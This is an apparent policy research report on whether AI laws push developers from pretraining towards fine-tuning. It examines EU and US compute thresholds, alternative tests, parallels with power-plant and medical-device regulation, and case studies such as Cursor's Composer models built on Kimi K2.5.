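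The proposal would be easy to apply, since developers already have to track compute. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that 15% of a 10^26 FLOP run would cost over $15 million, so the proposal would not affect individuals and small laboratories. It would remove most of the advantage of improving an old model to stay under the American threshold. In the EU, where all of a developer's own fine-tuning already counts, a 15% allowance would have the opposite effect: a developer could add 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP to a model trained with 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP and not have to count the addition.

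### Counting distillation and expansion

A law that counts only the compute used to train the final model misses what that model gained from other models. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest two ways to count distillation. A regulator could cover every student model whose teacher exceeded the threshold, even if the developer never released the teacher. Or it could lower the threshold for distilled models by the amount of compute that distillation saves. If distillation reduces compute by up to a factor of ten, the EU's threshold would fall from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP.

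Ten times is a generous estimate. Some of the evidence compares the size of a student with the size of its teacher, which is a poor guide to whether the two are equally capable. In one experiment that compared performance, the best distilled models needed 60% less compute than ordinary ones, a 2.5-fold reduction. A fixed tenfold adjustment would therefore put heavy duties on some models that gained much less from their teachers.

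A rule that covers models distilled from large models avoids the need to estimate how much compute distillation saved, but the distiller has to know how much compute was used to train the original model. Hacker and Holweg would similarly presume that a model distilled from one above the threshold has inherited its abilities, unless evidence shows otherwise. They also treat a distilled model as a new model, which would make the distiller a provider. Either approach would weaken the incentive to distil, which the Commission strengthened when it excluded the original model's training compute from the distilled model's total.

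In model expansion, a developer adds untrained parameters to a trained model and continues training. The larger model learns faster because part of it is already trained. Pistillo and Villalobos collect studies that found compute savings of 20% to 76% compared with training the larger model from scratch. If a model would take 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP to train from scratch and expansion saves half, the developer can reach the same ability with 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP. That is below the EU threshold, even though the EU counts the compute used to train the smaller model. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest a threshold of 5 × 10^24 FLOP for expanded models, or 2 × 10^24 to allow for the largest savings.

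They would also count unusually heavy computation that a model uses to answer a request, since this can substitute for training. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that no existing threshold law attaches duties to this computation.

### Measuring the change in behaviour

A regulator could instead test how differently the modified model behaves. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), another study for the Joint Research Centre, sets out how to do this. It doesn't represent the Commission's position, and it leaves the choice of threshold to policymakers.

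Their preferred method scores each model in four broad areas of ability and adds up the differences. Suppose the original scores 3, 4, 2 and 3, and the modified version scores 3, 4.5, 3 and 3. The distance between them is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, and the modified version counts as new if that exceeds the threshold. Small changes that move the scores in the same direction add up, so a company could not stay under the threshold by splitting a large change into many small ones, as long as the regulator compared the result with the original.

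The second method compares answers to individual multiple-choice questions:

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If the two versions agree at a rate of 0.8 and would agree at a rate of 0.5 by chance, their similarity is 0.6. This method detects narrower changes, but the result depends heavily on the questions. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the ability scores because the AI Act is concerned with general-purpose models.

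Neither method measures danger directly. A model that has lost its safety training may have the same abilities as before but be more likely to misuse them, which the ability scores would not show. The scores also count a loss of ability the same way as a gain, so a company that removed dangerous knowledge from a model could be treated as having made a new one.

Pacchiardi and colleagues expect testing to be "moderately burdensome", although the ability scores could come from tests they also propose for classifying general-purpose models. The tests may need little compute. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) found that a full audit of small fine-tuning procedures like its own took minutes to hours of compute, and that access was the bigger obstacle. But it argues that results from one trained copy of a model don't describe the next version, so a company that retrains every month might have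 to keep testing.

A behavioural test would remove the advantage of staying below a compute threshold. It would cover efficient methods that improve a model broadly, but still exempt narrow fine-tuning. However, companies would learn the result only after paying for the training. To reduce this problem, Pacchiardi and colleagues propose experiments on common methods to test whether compute, money or data can predict the change in behaviour.

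### Combining compute with risk

Hacker and Holweg keep the one-third threshold but add a second test, which they call consequence scanning. The fine-tuner considers what could go wrong because of its changes, how likely that is and how bad it would be. If it finds a major new risk, it becomes a provider even if it used very little compute. Fine-tuning on carefully chosen industrial data normally wouldn't make a company a provider, but fine-tuning on hate speech would, as would connecting a model to documents from a nuclear oversight agency.

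The last example involves no training. *Red Teaming AI Policy* suggests that companies might adapt a high-risk AI system through prompts instead of fine-tuning so they can argue they haven't substantially modified it, but Hacker and Holweg's test covers both methods.

They accept that testing every fine-tuned model thoroughly would be too much for many companies, and describe scanning as a moderate burden. Companies would still lose the certainty of a single number. In one example, a company fine-tunes a model on news reports about crimes, and the model falsely accuses somebody. They conclude that the scan should have revealed this risk and that the company is a provider. Many ordinary businesses train on text that names people, so the test could cover many more companies than the phrase "major risk" suggests. Companies would also have to look for the facts that would bring them under heavier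 duties, which gives them a reason not to look very hard.

On balance, the hybrid test makes fine-tuning less attractive for sensitive uses and leaves it almost as attractive for other uses. Hacker and Holweg would also link the test to product liability, so a company that becomes a provider under the AI Act would count as a manufacturer under the EU's revised product liability rules and could have to pay for injuries or damage that its changes cause. Ordinary negligence law applies to fine-tuners whether or not they become providers.

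### Testing ability instead of change

The industry submission proposes letting companies use capability tests as an alternative to compute thresholds. These tests measure the finished model's capability, so the same standard could apply to fine-tuned and newly pretrained models. If capability tests replaced compute thresholds entirely, a company would gain no regulatory advantage by reaching the same capability through fine-tuning.

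The submission admits that current benchmarks don't yet provide enough legal certainty, because models soon reach the top scores and no standard method exists. Companies would also have to pay for the tests and keep changing them.

The submission builds on a draft of the EU's code of practice, which spared a company from repeating the safety work for a modified version of a systemic-risk model. One condition was that the new version scored no higher than the original on any leading test of general ability. The submission proposes a looser condition, that the new version score no higher in a majority of relevant categories. A model could then improve greatly in two of the six categories it lists and still qualify. Those two could be autonomy and software engineering, which are among the abilities a regulator would most want to know about.

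### The size of the company or its spending

California and New York already base some duties on revenue, and Appenzeller and Perault argue in a paper for a16z for basing more duties on it. Revenue measures a company's ability to pay for compliance, and the figure is already in its accounts. A rule based only on revenue would not affect the choice between pretraining and fine-tuning, because the company would have the same duties either way. But a well-funded laboratory with no sales could pretrain a very powerful model without any duties, while a large retailer might have duties for a minor fine-tuning project. Companies could also avoid the duties by moving AI work into small subsidiaries, unless the law counted the whole group's revenue.

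Spending on the model is closer to what the law is trying to regulate. SB 1047 would have covered models above 10^26 operations only if they cost more than $100 million, and fine-tuned versions above its fixed compute threshold only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. The bill calculated these costs using average cloud prices. At Pistillo and Villalobos' estimate of $100 million for 10^26 operations, reaching the fine-tuning threshold would have cost about $30 million, so the $10 million condition would have made no difference until prices fell by two-thirds.

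The effect of a spending rule depends heavily on which costs it counts. A limit of $10 million would exempt Thomson Reuters' project if the law counted only the chips for the final training run, but not if it counted the whole programme. The industry submission argues that investment is a worse guide to a model's capability than compute, since two companies can pay very different amounts for equally capable models. A rule that did not count what the original developer spent on the base model would also preserve the incentive to fine-tune.

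### Should fine-tuners have duties at all?

The argument for regulating fine-tuners is that they can undo the original developer's safety work. Williams and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers cheaply removed a model's safety training while keeping most of its abilities. In others, fine-tuning on harmless data accidentally weakened the safeguards. If only the original developer has duties, a regulator may be unable to act against the company that made the model dangerous. The original developer could also set up a subsidiary to fine-tune the model on data the parent company is not allowed to use. If fine-tuners had their own duties, well-meaning ones would also know what they must do to comply.

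The main objection is the number and variety of companies involved. Microsoft's service for using and adapting OpenAI's models grew from over 1,000 organisations in early 2023 to over 18,000 by the end of that year. Williams and colleagues expect that some small companies would leave the market and others would ignore the rules, and a regulator could not watch them all. Fine-tuners may also know too little about the base model to find its risks. Few cases of harm from modified models have been verified, although it is hard to prove that a modification caused a particular harm.

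Lawmakers could ask the original developer to deal with these risks instead. The developer could check who its customers are, monitor or restrict what they do, and leave a safety margin in its own tests. But it might respond by forbidding modifications altogether or keeping customers under close surveillance. Fine-tuning would then become harder to buy, even though the fine-tuner had no legal duties.

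Williams and colleagues recommend starting with duties on original developers and voluntary guidance for everyone, and extending the law to some fine-tuners only if harm from modified models becomes common enough. The law would then cover a company that modified an already regulated model and either knowingly weakened its safeguards significantly or had other reasons, which could include heavy use of compute, to think the risk had become unacceptable. The company would have to register and show that its changes were safe or that it had dealt with the risk.

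This proposal would regulate far fewer companies than a low compute threshold would, and nobody could avoid it just by keeping training below a certain number of FLOP. A fine-tuner could still avoid it by starting from a smaller, unregulated model. It would also miss companies that accidentally weaken a model's safeguards and have no reason to suspect they have.

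## What happened in other industries that regulated new products more strictly than modified ones?

Many laws outside AI set stricter standards for new products than for old or modified ones. Economists call this vintage-differentiated regulation, or grandfathering when the old products are fully exempt. *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (Stavins, 2005) reviews the evidence on environmental rules of this kind. They delay the replacement of old equipment, which raises the total cost of reducing pollution, and in some cases they slow environmental progress. The best-measured example is American law on air pollution from power plants. The effects of American medical device rules are harder to measure, but those rules are a closer parallel to fine-tuning because a company can rely on a product already on the market.

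### New Source Review

In 1970, the US Congress made new power plants meet federal pollution limits and left most existing plants to the states. In 1977 it added New Source Review, which requires a company to get a permit before it builds a large new source of pollution. A new coal plant had to remove up to 90% of the sulphur dioxide from its exhaust, which in practice meant installing a scrubber. Plants that predated August 1977 were exempt unless their owners made a "major modification".

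The exemption was worth a lot of money. *Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022) cites official estimates that a scrubber for a 100-megawatt boiler cost $25 million to $150 million to install and $0.8 million to $2 million a year to run. Pollution controls made up about 20% to 27% of the capital cost of a plant with a scrubber. Permits for new coal boilers also took 496 days on average between 2002 and 2014.

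Lawmakers expected the old plants to close after about 30 years of service, but over 40% of the coal boilers running in 1977 were still running in 2018. Some would have lasted that long without the exemption, so Bialek and colleagues estimated its effect by comparing exempt boilers with covered ones, adjusting for age, size and state pollution rules.

*Still Your Grandfather's Boiler* (Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues, 2025), the published version of their study, found that the exemption lowered a boiler's chance of retiring in a given year by 2.4 percentage points, or 60%. Exempt boilers also ran about 1,150 more hours a year. The retirement figures imply that about 1.6% of exempt boilers retired each year, instead of the 4% that would have retired without the exemption. If those rates stayed constant, 72% of the exempt boilers would still be running after 20 years, instead of 44%.

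The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The 2022 draft estimated the effect at 1.5 percentage points and about 800 hours. The estimate of damage from extra sulphur dioxide changed far more, from up to $65 billion for 1998 in the draft to up to $2.5 billion a year in the published version. The draft also found a smaller effect where states regulated sulphur dioxide strictly, since old boilers there had less of an advantage.

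Other studies are less clear. Bushnell and Wolfram (2006) found in *The Economic Effects of Vintage Differentiated Regulations* that generating units in counties that failed the federal ozone standard were about three times as likely to retire as similar units elsewhere, even though replacements in the failing counties faced stricter rules. The difference was smaller where more of the surrounding state also failed the standard, as one would expect if owners kept old plants because nearby replacements were expensive too. Bialek and colleagues also cite a study of printing and paint factories that found no significant effect on the age of facilities.

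Older plants polluted more for the electricity they produced. According to *Air Emissions and Electricity Generation at U.S. Power Plants*, a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, generating units from 1978 or earlier produced 45% of the electricity from fossil fuels in 2010 but 75% of the sulphur dioxide. The exemption explains only part of this, because the older units mostly burned coal, which contains much more sulphur than gas.

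*Plant Vintages, Grandfathering, and Environmental Policy* (Heutel, 2010) tried to separate these effects with a model of when owners replace their boilers, fitted to data on about 1,800 boilers a year from 1985 to 1995. The model predicts that ending the exemption from the 1970 standards in 1985 would have cut sulphur dioxide emissions by 60% by 1995. The model also predicts that tightening the standards for new plants while keeping the exemption would have reduced investment in new boilers without raising emissions, because the lost investment would have been in coal boilers and not in cleaner oil or gas ones.

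The pattern is similar for cars. Heutel cites an early study in which stricter emission standards for new cars increased pollution in the short term. Bushnell and Wolfram cite evidence that fuel-economy standards for new vehicles increased sales of used ones.

### When a repair makes a plant new

A plant's owner could do "routine maintenance, repair and replacement" without losing the exemption. The Congressional Research Service's *Air Pollution* (2004) explains that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) decided what was routine case by case, based on the nature, extent, purpose, frequency and cost of the work. In 1990 a federal court agreed with the agency that a Wisconsin utility's "life extension" programme was too extensive to qualify. Under a separate rule, replacing parts counted as reconstruction if the new parts cost more than half as much as a comparable new facility.

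These rules left room for very large repairs. According to court documents described by Bialek and colleagues, some of Duke Energy's exempt plants were often or always out of service by the late 1980s. The company replaced or redesigned parts of the boilers between 1988 and 2000 instead of scrapping the plants, at several times the original cost of the whole generating unit.

In 1999 the US government took legal action against seven utilities and the federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority over work that went back 15 to 20 years. Bushnell and Wolfram (2012) found in *Enforcement of vintage differentiated regulations* that the tougher enforcement reduced capital investment at vulnerable plants but had no discernible effect on emissions or the plants' other inputs.

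Some of the discouraged work would have been useful. In 2000, Detroit Edison wanted to replace failing turbine blades with a design that used less fuel. An EPA official ruled that the replacement was a major modification, and the company eventually agreed to limit the plant's output to its previous level. The industry submission on the EU's draft guidelines raised the same concern, that the rules could discourage useful work, about minor safety fixes to AI models.

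In 2003, the EPA tried to replace its case-by-case test with a cost threshold. Replacing parts with equivalent ones would have counted as routine, and so been exempt, if it cost less than 20% of the replacement value of the equipment they belonged to and left the basic design unchanged. A court suspended the rule before it took effect, and a table of corrections from EPA (2021) shows the exemption without the 20% test. In their 2006 draft, Bushnell and Wolfram judged the threshold high enough to remove nearly all the risk for existing plants. The European Commission's one-third rule has much the same effect for fine-tuners.

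### Medical devices and the 510(k) route

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices by risk. A high-risk device, such as an implantable pacemaker, normally needs premarket approval, which requires the company to show in a clinical trial that the device is safe and effective. A moderate-risk device usually goes through the 510(k) process, in which the company only has to show, often with laboratory tests, that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market.

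The 510(k) route saves most companies the expense of a trial. It is also faster than full approval. According to *Recall Rates of Total Knee Arthroplasty Devices*, the FDA has up to 180 days to review an application for full approval and generally takes longer.

Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, counted 28,556 devices that reached the market between 2008 and 2017. Of these, 98.9% used the 510(k) route and 1.1% went through full approval. This is weak evidence that companies avoid full approval, because most of the devices were not risky enough to need it.

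*How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*, a systematic review, reports that between 2003 and 2007 the FDA evaluated 217 original applications for full approval of high-risk devices and 342 submissions for such devices through the easier 510(k) route. The 510(k) route therefore accounted for about 61% of the total, and the FDA cleared two-thirds of the devices submitted through it. GAO concluded that the FDA should either move these devices to a lower risk class or require full approval. The figures don't show how many companies changed a product's design to qualify for the 510(k) route.

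In the same review, 71% of the 113 most serious recalls from 2005 to 2009 involved 510(k) devices, but this doesn't show that they are riskier, because nearly all devices take that route. Dubin and colleagues followed each device over time and found that the chance of a recall within nine years was 12.6% for 510(k) devices and 32.0% for fully approved ones. For the most serious recalls, it was 0.9% and 5.8%.

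Riskier devices go through full approval, and more of them have follow-up studies after they reach the market, so a higher recall rate among them wouldn't mean that clinical trials make devices more dangerous. Recall rates also differ by type of device within the lighter 510(k) route. In *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices*, Dhawan, Boric and colleagues (2026) found a rate of 6.2% for plastic surgery devices and 11.4% for all others. To learn whether the lighter route is less safe, researchers would need to compare similar devices that took different routes.

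There is better evidence that small changes can add up. A company can show equivalence to a device that qualified by equivalence to an earlier one. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* traced these chains and examined 11 meshes that each had more than 100 descendants. Two predated the 1976 device law, so the FDA's website had no safety information about them, and six had no public summary. The summaries for the other three mentioned laboratory tests without giving details and included no clinical data.

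Fully approved devices can also change gradually after approval, through supplements their makers submit. Dubin and colleagues cite studies in which the median number of supplements per device ranged from 6.5 to 50. A change made through a supplement led to the recall of a Medtronic heart lead. In 2011 the Institute of Medicine recommended phasing out the 510(k) route, but it is still the main way devices reach the US market.

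Fine-tuning by several companies in turn, each staying below the one-third threshold, could add up in the same way.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

The effect sizes from power plants don't transfer to AI, mainly because the compliance costs are different. Pollution controls made up 20% or more of a new coal plant's capital cost, whereas The Future Society estimated that compliance for a large AI model would cost less than 1% of total investment. Small laboratories are more like utilities, because fixed compliance costs can take up a large share of their training budgets. If AI rules have an effect like that of New Source Review, it is most likely to appear among small developers.

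A power plant also lasts for decades, and its exemption saves money every year, but better base models overtake an old one within months or a few years. Under the earlier decision rule, the advantage of pretraining grows as the old model ages, so a developer that kept retraining an old model to avoid duties on a new one would soon fall behind. AI rules are therefore unlikely to keep obsolete models in use for long.

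But the incentive to fine-tune may last longer than any one model. The number of exempt power plants could only fall after 1977, whereas developers keep releasing new base models. A fine-tuner can move to each new model and still have lighter duties, as long as someone else keeps pretraining models and making them available.

A utility that triggers New Source Review has to install a scrubber on a plant it owns and can't cheaply replace. A fine-tuner that expects to exceed the one-third threshold can switch to another base model, so it has less reason than the utility to avoid making improvements. A developer whose own model is just below 10^25 FLOP is in a position closer to the utility's, because further training could bring the systemic-risk duties.

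Fine-tuners often get their base model free, so many would fine-tune even if the law treated fine-tuning and pretraining alike. A company that uses the 510(k) route must still design and make its own device, but an open-weight model gives a fine-tuner most of the finished product. The growth of fine-tuning is therefore weaker evidence of a regulatory effect than the delayed retirement of power plants. Bialek and colleagues cite what may be the closest industrial parallel, a cross-country study of companies that invest abroad. The companies' choices between buying existing businesses and building new ones were consistent with environmental rules that favoured existing plants.

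The effect will also be harder to measure in AI. Researchers could compare hundreds of boilers under rules that varied by age, size and location, but only a few companies pretrain large models. Companies may also act before a law applies. *Impacts of the Clean Air Act on the Power Sector from 1938-1994* studied coal plants in areas that failed federal air standards. Productivity fell by 20% at plants that predated the Clean Air Act of 1963, but not at newer ones. The 1963 act brought little enforcement, but it gave utilities reason to expect stricter rules, and they appear to have invested in cleaner technology early. A comparison of AI companies before and after August 2025, when the EU's duties began, would also miss any changes they made while the law was being negotiated.

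## Have AI companies moved from pretraining to fine-tuning, and is regulation the reason?

Few companies pretrain large models, so much of what is known about their choices comes from individual cases. In the best-documented cases, companies fine-tuned because it saved money, because they were short of chips, or because someone else had already published a strong model. Cursor, an American company that makes AI tools for programmers, did so much extra training on a Chinese base model that the EU's exemption for small modifications would not have covered it. Cursor then began pretraining its own model.

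Evidence that a law had caused a shift to fine-tuning could take several forms:

- many models just below a compute threshold and few just above it;
- companies giving up pretraining soon after a law passed or took effect, when nothing else had changed;
- companies covered by a law fine-tuning more than similar companies outside it;
- documents in which a company names the law as a reason for its choice.

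Evidence that regulation has pushed companies towards fine-tuning is hard to find or interpret. A cluster of models below a compute threshold could consist entirely of pretraining runs that companies scaled down to stay under it, with no move to fine-tuning. The EU's duties apply to any company that sells a model there, so comparing European and American companies doesn't separate regulated companies from unregulated ones. Companies have little reason to say publicly that they want to avoid a law, so a technical report that doesn't mention this motive is only weak evidence that the company didn't have it.

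The popularity of fine-tuning isn't evidence of a shift either. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), most AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps) rely on models from a few suppliers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek. Most companies that build on those models would probably never have pretrained their own, whatever the law.

### How many large models are there, and do they avoid the thresholds?

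Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, searched recent releases, benchmark leaderboards and popular downloads for models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. Its list, which runs to about the middle of 2025, has 33 models, plus another 22 that it believes are below the threshold but can't rule out. Two of the 33, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and xAI's Grok-3, have estimates above 10^26 FLOP, though the figure for Claude Opus 4 is speculative.

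| Training compute | Models counted | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10^23 FLOP | Over 180, in an older count by Epoch AI | |
| At least 10^25 FLOP | 33 by mid-2025, and 22 uncertain | 103 to 306 by the end of 2028, from Kumar and Manning |
| Over 10^26 FLOP | 2 by mid-2025 | About 30 by the start of 2027, from Epoch AI |

The counts are out of date and the forecasts extend past trends, so neither gives the number of large models today. The number of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has almost certainly risen a lot since mid-2025, but regulation could still have slowed that growth.

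Epoch AI also leaves out fine-tuned versions of models it has already counted, such as the many variants of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, so a company that switched from pretraining to heavy fine-tuning could disappear from the list. Counts of uploads to Hugging Face can instead overstate a shift to fine-tuning. The 80,000 modified Llama models listed there at the end of 2024 include hobbyists' experiments, and one popular base model can have thousands of modified versions even if no company has given up pretraining.

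Epoch AI's list allows a rough test of whether companies stop short of the EU's threshold. If they did, few models should be just above it. Six models have estimated training compute between 1.0 × 10^25 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP: Inflection-2, Inflection-2.5, Mistral Large, GLM-4, Pangu Ultra and Aramco's Metabrain. These runs would have needed the smallest cuts to stay within the threshold, and in the earlier worked example, companies would have stopped all six there. However, Inflection-2, GLM-4 and Mistral Large came out before the AI Act became law, so they aren't evidence of how developers behave now that its duties apply.

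The estimates are also too rough to show a cluster clearly. Epoch AI rates only nine of the 33 as high-precision. When a developer reveals too little, Epoch AI often infers compute from benchmark scores, and those estimates are wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. A model that used 9 × 10^24 FLOP could easily be estimated at anywhere from 4 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^25. In one of Epoch AI's tests, the method put a Qwen model that used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP at 1.5 × 10^25, wrongly placing it above the threshold.

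The European Commission could run a better test. It could use the compute figures in providers' notices to look for a gap just above the threshold, and request documentation to check for a cluster of models below it.

A company that stops at a compute threshold also falls further behind its rivals every year. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. A company that kept pace until it reached 10^25 FLOP and then stopped scaling up would be using a fifth of its rivals' compute after one year and 4% after two. Any cluster below the threshold would therefore probably consist of companies that stayed there only briefly or never planned to compete with the largest developers.

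### Cursor's Composer models

Cursor released a coding model called Composer 2 in March 2026 without saying that it was based on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Moonshot. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source* (2026) describes how Moonshot employees discovered the connection. Lee Robinson, a Cursor employee, then said that about a quarter of the training came from the base model and that Cursor had done the rest. Composer 2.5 followed in May with the same base. According to Cursor's *Composer* page, 85% of its compute went into Cursor's additional training and reinforcement learning.

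These percentages, together with Moonshot's figures, give an estimate of the compute. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) explains that Moonshot pretrained an earlier model, Kimi K2, on about 15 trillion tokens of text and then continued with about 15 trillion tokens of mixed text and images. The model has 1.04 trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for any one token, and the formula counts only those:

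6 × (32 × 10^9) × (30 × 10^12) = 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP

The second stage therefore roughly doubled the 3 × 10^24 FLOP that had gone into Kimi K2. The estimate leaves out Moonshot's reinforcement learning and its separate training of the part that processes images. Dividing it by the base model's share gives the total for each Composer model:

| | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute of the base model | 5.8 × 10^24 | 5.8 × 10^24 |
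| Base model's share of the total | 25% | 15% |
| Total compute | 2.3 × 10^25 | 3.9 × 10^25 |
| Cursor's own compute | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| Cursor's compute relative to the base | 300% | 567% |

A vendor's blog, Build Fast with AI (2026), gives a more detailed split for Composer 2.5: 7.5% for Kimi K2, 7.5% for the step to K2.5 and 85% for Cursor. This estimate is more credible because the two equal shares match the two equal batches of tokens.

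Under the EU's one-third rule, a company that modifies Kimi K2.5 becomes a provider once it uses more than 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP. Cursor used about nine times that much for Composer 2 and 17 times for Composer 2.5. It would have stayed within the limit only if the base model had accounted for at least 75% of the total compute, so Cursor exceeded the limit even if Robinson's "quarter" was not exact.

The conclusion also holds under the narrower count, which includes only compute that directly updates the weights. If 70% of Cursor's compute for Composer 2 went into generating attempts for reinforcement learning, the remaining 5.2 × 10^24 FLOP would still be 90% of the base model's compute. On these figures, the exemption for small modifications does not apply to either model.

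Both totals also exceed the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk, although the base model alone does not. The European Commission's guidelines leave this case unclear. A company that pretrained a model with 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP would clearly face the systemic-risk duties. Cursor could argue that it has only a provider's basic duties, and only for its own modification. If the Commission accepted that argument, Cursor would still have avoided the systemic-risk duties by fine-tuning.

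Cursor could also argue that Composer isn't a general-purpose model. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger told Bloomberg that Composer 2 was trained only on code and "won't be able to write poems". That can only be true of Cursor's own training, since Moonshot had already trained the base model on general text and images. Composer generates text, plans long projects and was trained with far more than 10^23 FLOP, so it meets the Commission's indicative test. It is less certain whether programming alone is a wide enough range of tasks to make a model general-purpose.

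Moonshot, which supplied the base model, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026) that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through a training service run by another company, Fireworks, under an authorised commercial partnership. This slightly complicates the question of who the provider is, because control of the weights can matter under the guidelines. Cursor is still the most likely provider, because it designed the training and sells the resulting model under its own name.

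### Why Cursor fine-tuned, and why it began to pretrain

*Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives technical reasons for choosing Kimi K2.5. Cursor compared base models on their programming knowledge, how well they predicted its internal code and how reliably they tracked changing information. It also considered how efficiently each would run.

The Decoder adds a commercial motive. Cursor sold access to models from Anthropic and OpenAI, whose coding products competed with its own, so its rivals influenced its costs. With its own model it could charge $0.50 per million input tokens, compared with $5 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The Decoder also suggests that Cursor kept quiet about Kimi to avoid admitting that it couldn't build a leading model from scratch. If Cursor had wanted to be treated as a fine-tuner under the AI Act, it would have had a reason to be open about its base model.

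Cursor itself emphasised a shortage of chips. When it announced a partnership with SpaceX, it wrote that it had wanted to push its training much further but had been "bottlenecked by compute". *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the deal, made in April 2026, gave SpaceX the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion. SpaceX has since bought the company.

Cursor changed course, saying it was using SpaceX's chips to train a much larger model from scratch with ten times more total compute. The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform* put the increase at ten to twenty times and reported that Cursor intended the model for work beyond coding. In July, SpaceX's AI division released Grok 4.5, which Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* calls the division's first model trained with Cursor. It isn't clear whether this is the model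 Cursor described.

Ten times the estimated compute of Composer 2.5 is 3.9 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 39 times the EU's threshold for systemic risk and almost four times California's threshold. Cursor moved towards pretraining once it could get the chips, even though the legal reasons to avoid it were, if anything, getting stronger. The Commission had gained the power to impose fines in August.

This is the closest thing available to a test of the rival explanations, but along with chips, SpaceX brought money and a team that had already pretrained the Grok models. SpaceX would already have needed staff and procedures to comply with the rules for large models, so complying for one more model probably cost less than it would have cost Cursor alone. The case is strong evidence that regulation wasn't Cursor's main reason for fine-tuning, but it doesn't rule out that regulation had some influence.

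### Models built for independence

Some institutions and companies want "sovereign AI", meaning models they can build, run and govern without depending on a foreign or commercial supplier. They disagree about whether that requires pretraining.

Chen and colleagues argue that Thomson Reuters could get most of what it wanted by retraining an open-weight model, and they describe training from scratch as economically inefficient. The company needed at most 368 Nvidia B200 chips at a time and about three dozen engineers and scientists, and the work took three months from the first experiments with its larger base model. The company controls its private data, its tools, the values it trains into the model and the timing of updates, but not the data that Alibaba used for pretraining.

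They put the training at 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, below the EU's threshold of 10^25. But for a fine-tuner, how this compares with the compute used to train the base model matters more. Alibaba's model uses 17 billion parameters for each token, so Thomson Reuters used less than a third of the original compute if Alibaba trained on more than about 13.5 trillion tokens. If Thomson Reuters could not find out or estimate the original compute, the Commission's fallback limit would apply, and 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP is almost 14 times that limit. Whether Thomson Reuters became a provider may therefore depend on what Alibaba disclosed.

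In South Korea, the telecommunications company SKT pretrained its own model instead. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a dataset of about 8.2 trillion tokens, with much more material on software engineering and tool use than its predecessor, because SKT wanted a model for long tasks. With that much data, a model would need to use over 2 trillion parameters per token to reach South Korea's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, so the country's safety duties for large models are very unlikely to have affected SKT's decision.

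EngGPT2, an Italian model whose developers present it as sovereign, is much smaller. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports a total of 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP, of which only about 0.6% came after the pretraining stages. The developers calculated the compute specifically to classify the model under the AI Act. They concluded that it was a general-purpose model without systemic risk, since it used less than a hundredth of the compute at which the Act presumes such risk. The total was also below the Commission's indicative figure of 10^23 FLOP, so they could have argued that the rules didn't cover the model at all. They accepted the basic duties instead, which suggests that these weren't a serious obstacle to pretraining a small model.

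In this group, the developers in Italy and South Korea pretrained, while Cursor and the Canadian company Thomson Reuters fine-tuned. If European or South Korean law were causing a shift to fine-tuning, we would expect the reverse. But four cases are far too few to compare countries. Developers can also value independence more than avoiding modest compliance costs. For example, a developer that pretrains because it wants to know exactly what went into its model can't get that knowledge by fine-tuning someone else's.

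### The pause in pretraining in 2025

Earlier versions of GPT each used roughly a hundred times as much compute as the one before, but GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, the month the EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply, so the timing could easily make regulation seem more important than it was. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes the change to a shortage of chips and to cheaper ways to improve a model.

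Continuing the old trend would have required a training run of about 10^27 FLOP. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that this would have needed at least 200,000 chips, and probably more, when OpenAI had around 500,000 at the start of 2025. The run would have occupied about half of OpenAI's chips for three months, while the company also needed them to serve users and run experiments. Reasoning training, which uses reinforcement learning to improve how a model works through problems, offered comparable gains for a small fraction of the cost.

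The law is a poor explanation for this pause. Epoch AI's list already included several OpenAI models above 10^25 FLOP, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, so OpenAI needed a compliance team whatever it did with GPT-5. Making one new model somewhat smaller would have saved little compliance work unless the model fell below the threshold.

Transformer's sources expected pretraining to start growing again because new data centres were opening and reasoning training was becoming expensive too. Epoch AI's researchers thought reasoning training could sustain its rate of growth for little more than another year. Josh You of Epoch AI did not expect a pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP until 2027.

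### Did pretraining runs grow in 2026?

Moonshot almost certainly used more compute to pretrain Kimi K3, released in July 2026, than Kimi K2.5. K3 uses 104 billion parameters for each token, according to a summary in *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026), compared with 32 billion in K2.5, so each token of training takes more than three times as much compute. If Moonshot used 30 trillion tokens again, the total would be about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP. The model would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP after about 16 trillion tokens. If Moonshot had been worried about the threshold, it could have kept the model smaller.

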